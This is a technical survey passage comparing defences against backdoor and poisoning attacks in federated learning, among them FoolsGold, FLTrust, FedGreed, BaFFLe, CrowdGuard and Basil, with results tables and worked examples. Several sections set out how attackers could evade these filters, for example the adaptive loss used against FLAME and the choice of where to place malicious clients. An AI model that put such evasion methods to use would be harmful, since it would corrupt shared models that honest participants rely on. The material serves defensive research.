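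FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are similar, but honest clients also send similar updates when their data are alike, as with two clinics serving the same town. It can miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplice with similar updates, or a group that varies its poisoned data or adds different noise to each update. In the mimic attack, where malicious clients copy an honest client's update, FoolsGold should catch the copies but would also penalise the honest client.

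Papers disagree about whether FoolsGold suits non-IID data. Nguyen and colleagues write that it works well when data are highly non-IID. They report that it completely stopped a backdoor on Reddit comments, where every client is a different person, but failed completely on CIFAR-10 images distributed randomly among clients. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, write that it performs poorly on non-IID data because honest updates may align there too. They report an attack success rate against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 of 0.3% with IID data and 70% with non-IID data.

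The two results on IID CIFAR-10 contradict each other, so the data can't be the whole explanation. The attacks were different, and the attackers in the first paper also trained their models to stay close to honest ones. FoolsGold works only when malicious clients resemble one another more than honest clients do, which depends on the attack as much as on the data.

### Snowball and voting for neighbours

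On non-IID data, honest and malicious updates are often mixed together, with no clear boundary between them. In *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*, Qin, Chen and colleagues address this with Snowball, a two-stage method that identifies which updates lie closest to each individual update.

1. For each update in turn, the server divides all the updates into clusters, starting from that update and the ones furthest from it. The update then "votes" for everything in its own cluster. The server repeats this for every layer of the network, gives more weight to clearer clusterings, and selects the 10% of updates with the most votes.
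2. The server trains a small neural network, a variational autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the differences between the selected updates. Such a network reconstructs familiar inputs best. The server adds the candidates whose differences from the selected updates it reconstructs most accurately, retrains it and repeats until it has accepted half of all the updates.

The defence thus treats an update as malicious at first if it lacks close neighbours, and later if it differs from the trusted group in an unfamiliar way. Comparing pairs also gives the autoencoder more training data, since five selected updates yield 20 ordered differences.

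With 20% of clients malicious, Snowball held attack success to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98% for plain averaging, and lost about 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On FEMNIST, which contains real people's handwriting, Snowball's first stage alone left attack success at 13.7%, and adding the second lowered it to 1.2%. However, Snowball keeps only 25 of 50 updates, so when 40 are honest it must discard at least 15 honest ones.

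The voting needs more than an honest majority. Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious and send nearly identical updates, while the 40 honest ones fall into five groups of eight with different data. Ignoring the weights, each malicious update gets ten votes and each honest one gets eight. The first stage selects five updates, so all five would be malicious, and the autoencoder would then learn to recognise differences between malicious updates. Qin and colleagues assume that this does not happen in the long run. Their argument for the second stage requires malicious updates to lie further apart than honest ones once training has progressed, the reverse of what FoolsGold requires.

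### FAROS and its moving threshold

A filter with fixed settings gives the attacker something to tune against. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *FAROS*, the server changes the filter's sensitivity from round to round. After normalising the updates, it measures how much their directions vary. Let $D$ be the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average. The server then raises the absolute value of every entry to the power

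$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D}$$

and restores the sign. A power above 1 exaggerates differences: with $\varphi = 2$, entries of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. When the updates are close together, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign of a stealthy attack, the exaggeration is strong. When they are spread out it is weak, so as not to penalise honest clients with unusual data.

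Next, the server finds a core group of clients with the smallest total distance to everyone else, averages their adjusted updates, and keeps the clients closest to that average, treating those farther away as attackers. An earlier method, Scope, started from a single update instead of a core group, so one bad choice could skew the whole filter.

The tests drew 20 of 200 clients per round. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 0.5% for model replacement and 2.7% for a rare-input backdoor, compared with 65% and 64% under plain averaging. Scope had already reached 1.6% and 5.1%, so the improvement is small. A discrepancy in the paper is about as large, since the rare-input result is 2.7% in its table but 4.7% in its text. Each of the two new components, used alone, did worse than Scope against the rare-input backdoor.

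Hu and colleagues assume that most clients in each round are honest, and they don't report results for different shares of malicious clients. A few attackers could also exploit the adaptive setting by sending scattered updates, which would raise $D$ and weaken the exaggeration for the other attackers.

### FedSurrogate and the cost of false alarms

Abacha and colleagues focus on the honest clients that filters reject by mistake. Their server measures how much the updates disagree in each layer of the network. It then clusters clients using only the five layers with the most disagreement, on the theory that the backdoor is concentrated there. As in FLAME, the trusted cluster must contain more than half of the clients. A second check uses each client's record over many rounds to remove some clients from the trusted group and readmit others.

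The remaining suspects still contribute, but the server replaces their suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. Implementers need to be careful with the second check, because the paper describes a high score as typical of honest clients but its rule readmits clients with low scores.

The table shows results on non-IID CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients out of 20, in percent.

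| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.8 | 90.3 | none |
| FoolsGold | 70.4 | 87.3 | 42.1 |
| FLAME | 1.9 | 83.2 | 31.9 |
| Snowball, without the autoencoder | 5.0 | 69.9 | 87.6 |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6 | 87.9 | 9.1 |

FedSurrogate stops the backdoor about as well as FLAME and keeps almost five more percentage points of accuracy. FLAME's false alarms are probably due to its minimum cluster size. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster it accepts has 11 members, and keeping 11 of 16 honest clients means rejecting 31% of them. The Snowball row is not a fair test of the full method because it leaves out the autoencoder, which brings back most of the honest clients.

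Results for the same filter also vary widely between papers. Qin and colleagues measured a 97% attack success rate against FLAME on CIFAR-10, while Abacha and colleagues measured 1.9% with the same share of malicious clients, the same share of poisoned data and a similar trigger. The papers used different networks and numbers of clients, and possibly different amounts of noise, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how FLAME would perform in another system.

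FedSurrogate stops protecting the model well before half the clients are malicious. Attack success stayed below 1.6% up to a malicious share of 35%, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. Cluster size may again be the reason. With nine malicious clients out of 20 (45%), the trusted cluster needs all 11 honest clients to reach its required size. If even one of them looks unusual, no all-honest cluster is large enough. Clean accuracy remained at 84% to 85% throughout, so the operator would have had no warning.

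### An attacker who knows the filter

Most of these tests use attacks designed before the defence. Like much of the theory on robust aggregation, *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one.

Against FLAME, each malicious client trains its model $w$ to minimise

$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(1 - \cos(w, w_c)\big) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \ell - \|u\|\big)^2,$$

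where $L$ is the loss on clean and poisoned data together, $C$ is the cluster of honest models that FLAME would accept and $u$ is the client's update. The second term keeps the model's direction close to the cluster's. The third penalises updates shorter than $\ell$, so that the attacker uses all the length that clipping allows and the backdoor is strong enough to survive the noise.

On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 achieved 56% attack success against FLAME, and eight achieved 98%. Both malicious shares, 10% and 40%, are below the 50% at which FLAME failed in its own paper. FLAME did better on MNIST, where eight attackers were needed to break it. Fenaux and colleagues suspect this is because a smaller network leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

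Their explanation is that defences fall into two types. Filters and robust rules stop malicious updates that differ a lot from honest ones but must let small differences through, or the model would learn nothing. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean data erases weak backdoors but cannot erase a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker can get past either type alone by choosing how far its update deviates. When both are used, the attacker needs a deviation small enough to pass the first defence and large enough to survive fine-tuning, and there may be no such size.

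They tested this by adding fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images to existing defences. In the table, "Multi-Metrics" keeps the 30% of clients that score best on a combination of three distances, and "median of means" is bucketing followed by a median. Attack success is measured with eight malicious clients in the first three rows, and with the number of malicious clients that broke the defence in the last two.

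| Defence | Attackers needed out of 20, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning (%) | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations "undefeated", apparently because attack success stayed below 50%. That threshold is generous, since a backdoor that works on a third of triggered inputs would be a serious problem in a face-recognition lock, where the attacker can try again. Undefended models in the same experiments had clean accuracy of 83% to 85%, so the two safest combinations also reduced accuracy by seven points or more.

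The improvement over the filters alone is still large, and it held on non-IID data and on MNIST. But it depends on clean reference data, which the filters were designed to work without. The paper also argues that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination, because only the size of the deviation matters. However, a backdoor might survive fine-tuning for other reasons, such as its inputs being too rare to appear in 2,000 clean images.

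### Filters for a malicious majority

No rule can determine from updates alone which of two equally plausible groups is malicious, so a filter that works with a malicious majority must assume something else about the attackers. *FedAMM*, by Gai, Wang and colleagues, assumes that malicious models resemble each other more than honest ones do, and that the attackers don't know how the server defends itself.

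The server compresses the models to a few dimensions and sorts them into several clusters. It then ranks each model's parameters by importance, which is the size of the parameter times the size of its latest change. Models that share the same most and least important parameters get a high score. The server adds up the scores in each cluster and keeps the cluster with the lowest total. It then clips that cluster's updates and adds noise to the layers that change least.

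With 80% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was 1.14% on MNIST, 0.28% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 5.53% on CIFAR-10. With 90% malicious, it was 3.01% on MNIST. Every other method in the MNIST comparison that did not use reference data, including FoolsGold, had an attack success rate above 99% once most clients were malicious.

All the malicious clients in these experiments ran the same simple attack, training on images with a fixed pixel pattern, so they resembled each other. Attackers who knew the defence could use different triggers or poison different shares of their data, as in the test where attackers got past FLAME's clustering. Honest clients with similar data would also look suspicious. Gai and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite pattern, in which honest models, but not malicious ones, agree on the important parameters. They report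 that the pattern reverses when malicious clients are the majority.

Another problem is that the printed scoring formula adds scores instead of averaging them, so a larger cluster tends to have a higher total. Suppose 32 of 40 clients are malicious, the honest and malicious clients each form one cluster, and every model has the same positive score. The server would correctly keep the eight honest clients, but only because they are fewer. With 32 honest clients and eight malicious ones, it would keep the malicious cluster. Averaging the scores would remove this effect, and anyone implementing the method should check whether the published results used sums or averages.

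*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defends against malicious clients without having to identify them. It divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. Clients share only the feature extractor, and each keeps its own classifier. Malicious clients may train their classifiers to label a triggered image "bird", but honest clients never receive those classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report low attack success with up to 90% of clients malicious, for attacks that use pixel triggers, natural features or rare inputs.

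This defense assumes that the backdoor sits mainly in the classifier, rather than that most clients are honest. An attacker could instead train the feature extractor to give triggered images the same features as real birds. An honest client's classifier, trained only on clean data, would then label the triggered images "bird".

The reported attack success is also an average over the honest clients' own models, because FL-PLAS doesn't produce one complete shared model. This design may suit hospitals that each have enough labelled scans to train a classifier, but it doesn't suit a company that wants to ship one finished model to new users, or a client whose data cover only two of the ten classes.

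## Scoring updates on trusted data or by other clients' tests

A server with a few labelled examples that it knows are clean can test each update separately, instead of only comparing it with the others. It can then detect an update that ruins the model's performance on those examples, even if ninety clients in a hundred send similar ones. Clients also hold labelled data, so the server can ask them to test updates, but some of those clients may be malicious.

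### FLTrust and the server's own update

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, usually 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would. It uses the resulting update, $x_0$, to evaluate the clients' updates.

1. For each client's update $x_i$, the server computes the cosine of its angle to $x_0$: $c_i = \frac{x_i \cdot x_0}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_0\|}$.
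2. It gives the client a trust score of $\max(0, c_i)$, so an update that points away from the server's gets no weight.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $x_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$x = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\frac{\|x_0\|}{\|x_i\|}\,x_i.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and three malicious ones send (−10, 0). The malicious updates have a cosine of −1, so they get zero weight and the result is exactly (0.8, 0.6). It would be the same with 300 malicious clients. An attacker who knows the rule can do better by having the malicious clients send (6, −8), which has a cosine of 0.6. The result is then about (0.69, −0.14). The first parameter still moves in the right direction, but the second doesn't, because the server's update is zero there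 and doesn't indicate which direction is right.

In tests on non-IID MNIST data, every part of the rule mattered. Without the rescaling, an attack that multiplies updates by 100 raised the error rate to 94%. Without the cut-off at zero, training failed under every attack. The clients' updates also improved the model considerably, since training only on the server's 100 examples gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

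Cao and colleagues also proved that the learned parameters end up within a bounded distance of the best ones, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data. With $m_0$ reference examples and $d$ parameters, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/m_0}$ and does not depend on the number of honest clients. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the bound is of little use for a neural network.

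In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, a scaled-up backdoor had a 2% success rate against FLTrust and 96% against the median and the trimmed mean. On MNIST, existing attacks did little damage to FLTrust even when 90% of clients were malicious. The paper is inconsistent about how many malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate when the attack is designed specifically against it and the attacker knows $x_0$ and every honest update. One passage gives 90% and another gives about 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

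The backdoor test was also easy to pass, since rescaling undoes exactly what the attacker did. In *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024) tested backdoors that the same malicious clients reinforced in every round from the start of training. With 10%, 20% and 40% of updates malicious, FLTrust sometimes delayed the backdoor but never prevented it. They attribute this to the attacker training mostly on the ordinary task, so that its update points in much the same direction as an honest one.

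Their own defence compares the models' outputs instead of their parameter changes. The server trains a model on its clean data and measures, for each class, how far that model's output scores have shifted from the global model's. It then excludes any client whose largest shift is more than a set multiple of the server's. This stopped the backdoors even at 40%. The multiple was 2 on two datasets but 1.1 on the third, so an operator can't assume one setting will work everywhere.

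### FedGreed and ranking by loss

*FedGreed* uses the reference data more directly. Let $L_S(w)$ be the loss of model $w$ on the server's data.

1. Every client trains from $w_t$ and sends back its model.
2. The server computes the loss of each model and sorts them from lowest to highest, as $w_{(1)}, \dots, w_{(n)}$.
3. It starts with $w_{(1)}$ and adds the next model to the average for as long as this lowers the loss of the average, $\bar{w}_j = \frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j} w_{(i)}$.
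4. When adding a model no longer helps, it stops and sends out the last average that did as $w_{t+1}$.

Suppose the numbers sent by the seven clients in the earlier example are whole models, and the loss on the server's data is the squared distance from 1.04. The best single model is 1.0, with a loss of 0.0016. Averaging it with the second best, 1.1, gives 1.05 and a loss of 0.0001. Adding the third, 0.9, would bring the average back to 1.0 and raise the loss, so the server stops and keeps 1.05. The result is the same whether the two malicious clients send 10 or 1.2, and it would be the same if 50 malicious clients sent 10. It differs from the honest average of 1.0 only because the loss on the server's data is lowest at 1.04.

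For any honest client $h$,

$$L_S(w_{t+1}) \le L_S(w_{(1)}) \le L_S(w_h).$$

The new model is therefore at least as good on the server's data as any honest client's model. This guarantee requires only one honest client per round, and the operator doesn't have to guess $f$. A malicious model can rank first only if its loss is lower than that of every honest model, which rules out crude sabotage. However, a backdoored model can have a low loss on clean data.

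FedGreed is already a form of model selection. Its candidates are the averages of the best one, two, three and so on up to $n$ models, and the server keeps the one it finds best. But the clients all train in parallel from the same $w_t$, so none of them builds on another's work within a round. Every client also starts the next round from the single model the server kept, even if it was a bad choice, whereas Basil's clients each keep several models.

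Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, describe a closely related method that splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and averages only the updates from the low-loss group. They add that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server, which may suit a consortium in which one hospital has good labelled data.

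### What FedGreed's experiments found

The experiments used ten clients and 50 rounds, with attacks starting in round 10. Some malicious clients swapped the labels in their training data ("label flipping"), and others added random noise to their models. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in percent, from round 10 onwards. "Similar" data means a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and "different" 0.1.

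| Dataset and clients' data | Malicious clients out of 10 | Attack | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 5 | Label flipping | 61.6 | 22.7 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 8 | Label flipping | 52.5 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 8 | Noise | 32.8 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, different | 3 | Noise | 10.2 | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar | 8 | Noise | 83.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
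| Fashion-MNIST, different | 3 | Noise | 19.4 | 79.8 | 64.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, different | 8 | Label flipping | 52.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, similar | 8 | Label flipping | 96.8 | 32.4 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, different | 8 | Noise | 14.1 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

When clients had similar data, FedGreed worked well even with a malicious majority, a setting in which the other rules have no guarantee. When clients had very different data, it failed against noise on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at every share of malicious clients tested, including three in ten. The paper calls this a "rare vulnerability", but it would not be rare for an operator with very non-IID data. On Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients, Multi-Krum scored 60 points higher than FedGreed.

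The paper explains that the guarantee compares the new model only with the best single client's model, and when clients' data differ greatly, even that client may make hardly any progress. Loss can also be a poor measure of honesty here. Suppose an honest client has data from only two of the ten classes, and its model gives those two a probability of 0.496 each and every other class 0.001. Its average loss on data with all ten classes is about 5.7. A useless model that gives every class 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so the server would rank it above the honest one.

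The server also had a lot of data. It held each dataset's whole test set and used half of it for scoring. On CIFAR-10, that half is 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training. The paper doesn't compare FedGreed with a model trained on those 5,000 images alone. With eight of ten clients malicious, an operator would most want to see this comparison, because it would show whether federated learning still worked better than training on the server's own data.

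### How large and representative the reference data must be

FLTrust needs far less data than FedGreed's server had. On non-IID MNIST, 100 examples were enough, and using 500 lowered the error only slightly. The mix of classes matters more than the number of examples. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 examples from one class and the rest evenly from the other nine. The table gives the resulting error rates in percent. In the columns marked "attacked", 20% of clients are malicious and use the attack designed against FLTrust.

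| Share from one class | Examples of each other class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | about 7 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| 60% | about 4 | 21 | 68 | 8 | 13 |
| 80% | about 2 | 90 | 90 | 11 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |

At 60% bias on CIFAR-10, the biased data lowered accuracy by three points without an attack and by 48 points under attack. An operator who tested the system with only honest clients would probably not notice the problem. *XFED* (2026) ran a similar test on the Purchase dataset and also found that more bias lowered accuracy without an attack and made attacks more damaging.

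*FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that one cause is the low trust scores given to honest clients with unusual data. If the reference data contain no 5s, a client whose data are mostly 5s may lose nearly all its influence. The gap also helps attackers, because even if two of the 100 reference examples were 5s, a model that got both wrong would lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

Collecting 100 representative examples is easy for some tasks. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such data, and anyone can label digits. It is harder for rare diseases, or when the operator doesn't know which classes the clients have. The examples must also be clean. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons them or if they come from the internet.

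*FL-OA* (2026) describes the assumption that the server has a clean dataset as an obstacle to real use. An earlier proposal was to have a third party hold the data, but *FL-OA* notes that this party's data may also differ from the clients'. Other researchers are trying to work with imperfect data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) uses the server's data for both training and filtering, along with a robust aggregation rule. It builds on earlier work in which the server's dataset could be small and unlike the clients' data. *FedGuard* (2025) aims to handle very non-IID data and a malicious majority together.

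### Asking clients to test models

Together, clients usually have more varied data than any server could collect. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore has clients test each other's updates. The server averages small groups of updates into "sub-models" and sends each one to a few clients, who report which classes it gets wrong. If one tester objects, the server halves the sub-model's weight, and if more than half object, it drops the sub-model.

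With non-IID data, the clients testing an update must have examples of the relevant classes. Clients therefore tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and the server uses this to choose testers. This deals with the missing-class problem as long as several honest clients hold each class. But it reveals to the server which classes each client holds, and a malicious client could falsely claim to have a class to be chosen as a tester.

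### BaFFLe

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients test only the combined global model. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

1. After averaging, the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last 21 models that it accepted.
2. Each client runs all of these models on its own data. For every class, it records how often each model misses that class and how often it wrongly predicts it.
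3. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.
4. If the latest change is much more of an outlier than recent ones were, the client votes to reject the new model.
5. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject it, the server discards the whole round and goes back to the previous model.

The method assumes that a backdoor tends to disturb a model's errors on one or two classes, even if overall accuracy hardly changes. On CIFAR-10 with $q = 5$, the clients caught every backdoor in the main test and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server testing alone also caught every backdoor but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. Some attackers adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the test on their own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings, while the server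 and clients together missed none, because an attacker can't easily tune a model to pass a test on data the attacker has never seen.

The method depends on a stable history of models. In the main test, the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds. The number of past models also matters. On handwritten characters, the clients missed every attack when they compared the new model with 11 earlier ones, but caught them all with 21. If each model is 10 MB, each voter receives about 200 MB for 21 models, or about 20 MB with compression.

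### How many voters may be malicious

Suppose $f$ of $n$ voters are malicious, and rejecting a model takes $q$ votes. Then $q$ must be greater than $f$, so that the malicious voters cannot reject a clean model by themselves, and at most $n - f$, so that the honest voters can reject a bad one by themselves. Both conditions can hold only if $f < n/2$. With ten voters, four of them malicious, $q$ must be 5 or 6.

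This assumes that every honest voter notices the attack. In the tests with attackers who knew the defence, up to five of the ten voters usually missed it. If a share $e$ of honest voters miss an attack, only $(1 - e)(n - f)$ votes against the model are certain, and the limit becomes

$$f < \frac{1 - e}{2 - e}\,n.$$

For ten voters and $e = 0.5$, the limit is 3.3 malicious voters. Even three may be too many in practice, because $q$ would have to be at least 4 and only three or four of the seven honest voters would notice the attack. Honest voters who reject clean models by mistake would lower the limit further.

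A random draw of voters, like a random draw of clients for training, can include too many malicious clients. If 20% of a large population is malicious, at least four of ten voters will be malicious about 12% of the time. If 10% is malicious, this falls to about 1.3%. Drawing voters separately has one advantage over comparing updates with each other, which is that the voters may still be mostly honest when most clients in a training round are malicious. But voting can't protect a system when most of all its clients are malicious, whereas a server with good reference data sometimes can.

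### CrowdGuard

Counting errors can miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines the network's layers, on the assumption that a backdoor must change what happens in some of them.

Each client receives all the individual models and runs them on its own data. For every layer, it measures how far each model's output is from the global model's, then divides that distance by the distance for its own model, which it trusts. It then reduces the results to one number per model and applies statistical tests for outliers. If the tests find any, the client splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious and repeats the tests on the rest.

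The server divides the clients' lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and follows the most common list among those that remain. Simple majority voting would be fragile, because with 49 malicious voters out of 100, a couple of mistakes by honest clients could let a backdoored model through.

CrowdGuard requires special hardware and more than half of the clients in each round to be honest. A client could infer private data from other clients' models, so both the clients and the server run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that hides its contents and lets outsiders verify which program is running. This keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can still produce a false vote by running the correct program on false data.

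In the experiments, CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as malicious or honest in almost all settings, including one with 49 malicious clients out of 100 and one in which no two clients shared a class. The exception was when training had only just started. CrowdGuard then accepted every model, but the backdoor did not take effect. A client took about 30 seconds to test 20 models.

Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe and found that it left a backdoor that succeeded 80% of the time. The model they used was much less mature than the one in BaFFLe's main test, which may explain part of the difference. In the tests where CrowdGuard had a nearly perfect record, the attackers tried to imitate an honest model's layer outputs but could measure these only on their own data. An attacker with data very similar to the honest clients' would be a harder test, and such data are easy to get for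 a simple task such as recognising digits.

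## Passing a pool of candidate models around a ring of clients

In the undefended chain described earlier, each client must continue from the model its predecessor sent, so one malicious client can discard everyone's work. Basil keeps the chain but lets each client choose from several predecessors' models. It needs no server, and clients test the models only on their own data.

### One round of Basil

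Before training, the clients agree on a random order. They share and sort their identifiers, then each feeds the same seed into a pseudo-random number generator, so everyone computes the same shuffle without a coordinator. The last client sends to the first, which closes the ring, and the order stays fixed throughout training. Each client starts with a candidate pool of $S$ copies of the initial model.

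The clients then take turns. On its turn, a client does the following.

1. It computes the loss of each model in its pool on a small random batch of its own data.
2. It picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. It takes one training step from that model, using the same batch.
4. It sends the result to the next $S$ clients, and each of them adds it to its pool and drops the oldest model there.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its loss is lowest at 1, and a training step halves the parameter's distance to 1. Six clients start from 0 with $S = 3$. Clients 3 and 6 are malicious and always send 10.

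| Client | Candidate pool | Model it picks | Model it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 (malicious) | any | any | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.75, 10 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.75, 10, 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 6 (malicious) | any | any | 10 |
| 1, next round | 0.875, 0.94, 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The malicious clients waste their two turns but don't undo the other clients' training. The clients don't average their models, and training ends with a separate model at every client. Elkordy and colleagues therefore usually report the accuracy of the worst model held by an honest client.

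### Why f + 1 models are enough

A full pool holds models from $S$ different clients. If at most $f$ clients are malicious and $S = f + 1$, at least one model in the pool comes from an honest client, wherever the malicious clients are on the ring. This holds even without an honest majority. With 60 malicious clients out of 100, a pool of 61 models still contains at least one from an honest client.

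The majority limit doesn't apply here because each client can test the models on its own data. The test's reliability depends on how well those data represent the other clients' data.

A smaller pool can fail. Suppose that clients 3 and 4 in the example are malicious and that $S = 2$. Client 5's pool then holds only two 10s, so it trains from 10 and sends 5.5. Client 6, even if honest, must choose between 10 and 5.5, and everything that clients 1 and 2 learned is lost. In general, $S$ malicious clients in a row can replace every model in the pool, which gives them the same power as a malicious last client in an undefended chain.

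The drawback of a large pool is that each client must receive, store, test and send $S$ models per round. With 100 clients, 33 of them malicious, the full guarantee requires $S = 34$, so each client sends 3.4 GB per round for a 100 MB model. If up to $d$ clients may also drop out, each client must send its model to the next $f + d + 1$ clients but still keeps only the newest $f + 1$ models.

### How small the pool can be

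If the order is random, a long run of malicious clients is unlikely, and a pool much smaller than $f + 1$ may be safe enough. Take any $S$ consecutive positions. The first holds a malicious client with probability $f/n$, the second then does with probability $(f-1)/(n-1)$, and so on. The probability that all $S$ are malicious is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{S-1}\frac{f-i}{n-i} = \frac{f!\,(n-S)!}{(f-S)!\,n!}.$$

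A run can start at any of the $n$ positions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le n\cdot\frac{f!\,(n-S)!}{(f-S)!\,n!} = \frac{f!\,(n-S)!}{(f-S)!\,(n-1)!}.$$

With 100 clients, 33 of them malicious, the bound is 5.3 in 10,000 at $S = 10$ and 4 in 10 million at $S = 15$. The table gives results from the same formula for other cases with 100 clients.

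| Pool size $S$ | 20 malicious | 33 malicious | 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1% | 32% | no useful bound |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.053% | 5.9% |
| 15 | negligible | 0.00004% | 0.09% |
| $f + 1$ | 0 ($S = 21$) | 0 ($S = 34$) | 0 ($S = 51$) |

The true probabilities are somewhat lower, because the sum counts a run of 11 malicious clients twice when $S = 10$. At the other extreme, with $S = 2$ and 33 malicious clients, the ring has almost 11 adjacent malicious pairs on average, and Elkordy and colleagues observed failure in every trial.

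These probabilities cover a whole training run, because Basil draws the order only once. Robust aggregation with random sampling risks a bad draw in every round. If Basil redrew its order in each of 500 rounds, the bound for $S = 10$ and 33 malicious clients would rise from 0.053% to 27%. But a bad draw does more damage when the order is fixed, because the same consecutive malicious clients cut the ring in every round.

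### Attackers who choose their positions

The small-pool bound assumes that malicious clients land in random positions, which is doubtful if an attacker can choose which clients to hijack. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, say that most tests of decentralised training ignore this possibility. They study gossip networks, in which each client repeatedly averages its model with its neighbours' models. Their attacker knows the network and picks the set of clients whose messages will reach honest clients with the most total weight by the end of training. Across six kinds of network, malicious clients placed this way consistently did more damage than the same number placed in other ways, and the advantage persisted when honest clients used robust aggregation.

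They did not test Basil, but we can calculate the effect on a ring. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and placed at random, and $S = 10$, the chance that all ten are consecutive is about 6 in a trillion. An attacker who can choose ten consecutive clients is certain to cut the ring.

Basil may make it easy for an attacker to choose which clients to hijack. Elkordy and colleagues suggest the number of clients as an example of a common seed, and anyone who knows that number and the clients' identifiers can compute the order in advance. An unpredictable seed would prevent this, but an attacker could still hijack clients once the order is known, because it never changes. Setting $S = f + 1$ avoids the problem, since that guarantee holds wherever the malicious clients are in the ring.

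### What the convergence proof assumes

Elkordy and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for $S = f + 1$, IID data and a convex loss $L$. Let $M$ bound how fast the gradient can change, let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of a client's gradient, and let $T$ be the number of training steps that honest clients take. With a step size of $1/M$, the average $\bar w$ of the models along the way satisfies

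$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar w)] - L(w^*) \le \frac{M\,\|w_0 - w^*\|^2}{2T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial model and $w^*$ the best one. With 67 honest clients and 500 rounds, $T$ is 33,500. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains however long it lasts. The paper calls this a linear rate, although optimisation theory usually reserves that term for errors that shrink by a constant factor per step.

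The proof shows that Basil reduces to an ordinary chain of honest clients, unaffected by the malicious ones. It first ranks the models in a client's pool by expected loss, with the newest honest model best, followed by older honest models and then all malicious models. Each honest client therefore picks the model of its nearest honest predecessor.

The appendix states that the expected loss of malicious models is "supposed to be higher" than that of honest models, and the only reason it gives is that malicious clients send faulty models. The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker's models do worse on the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who tries to do well on it, for instance with a backdoored model that performs well on ordinary data.

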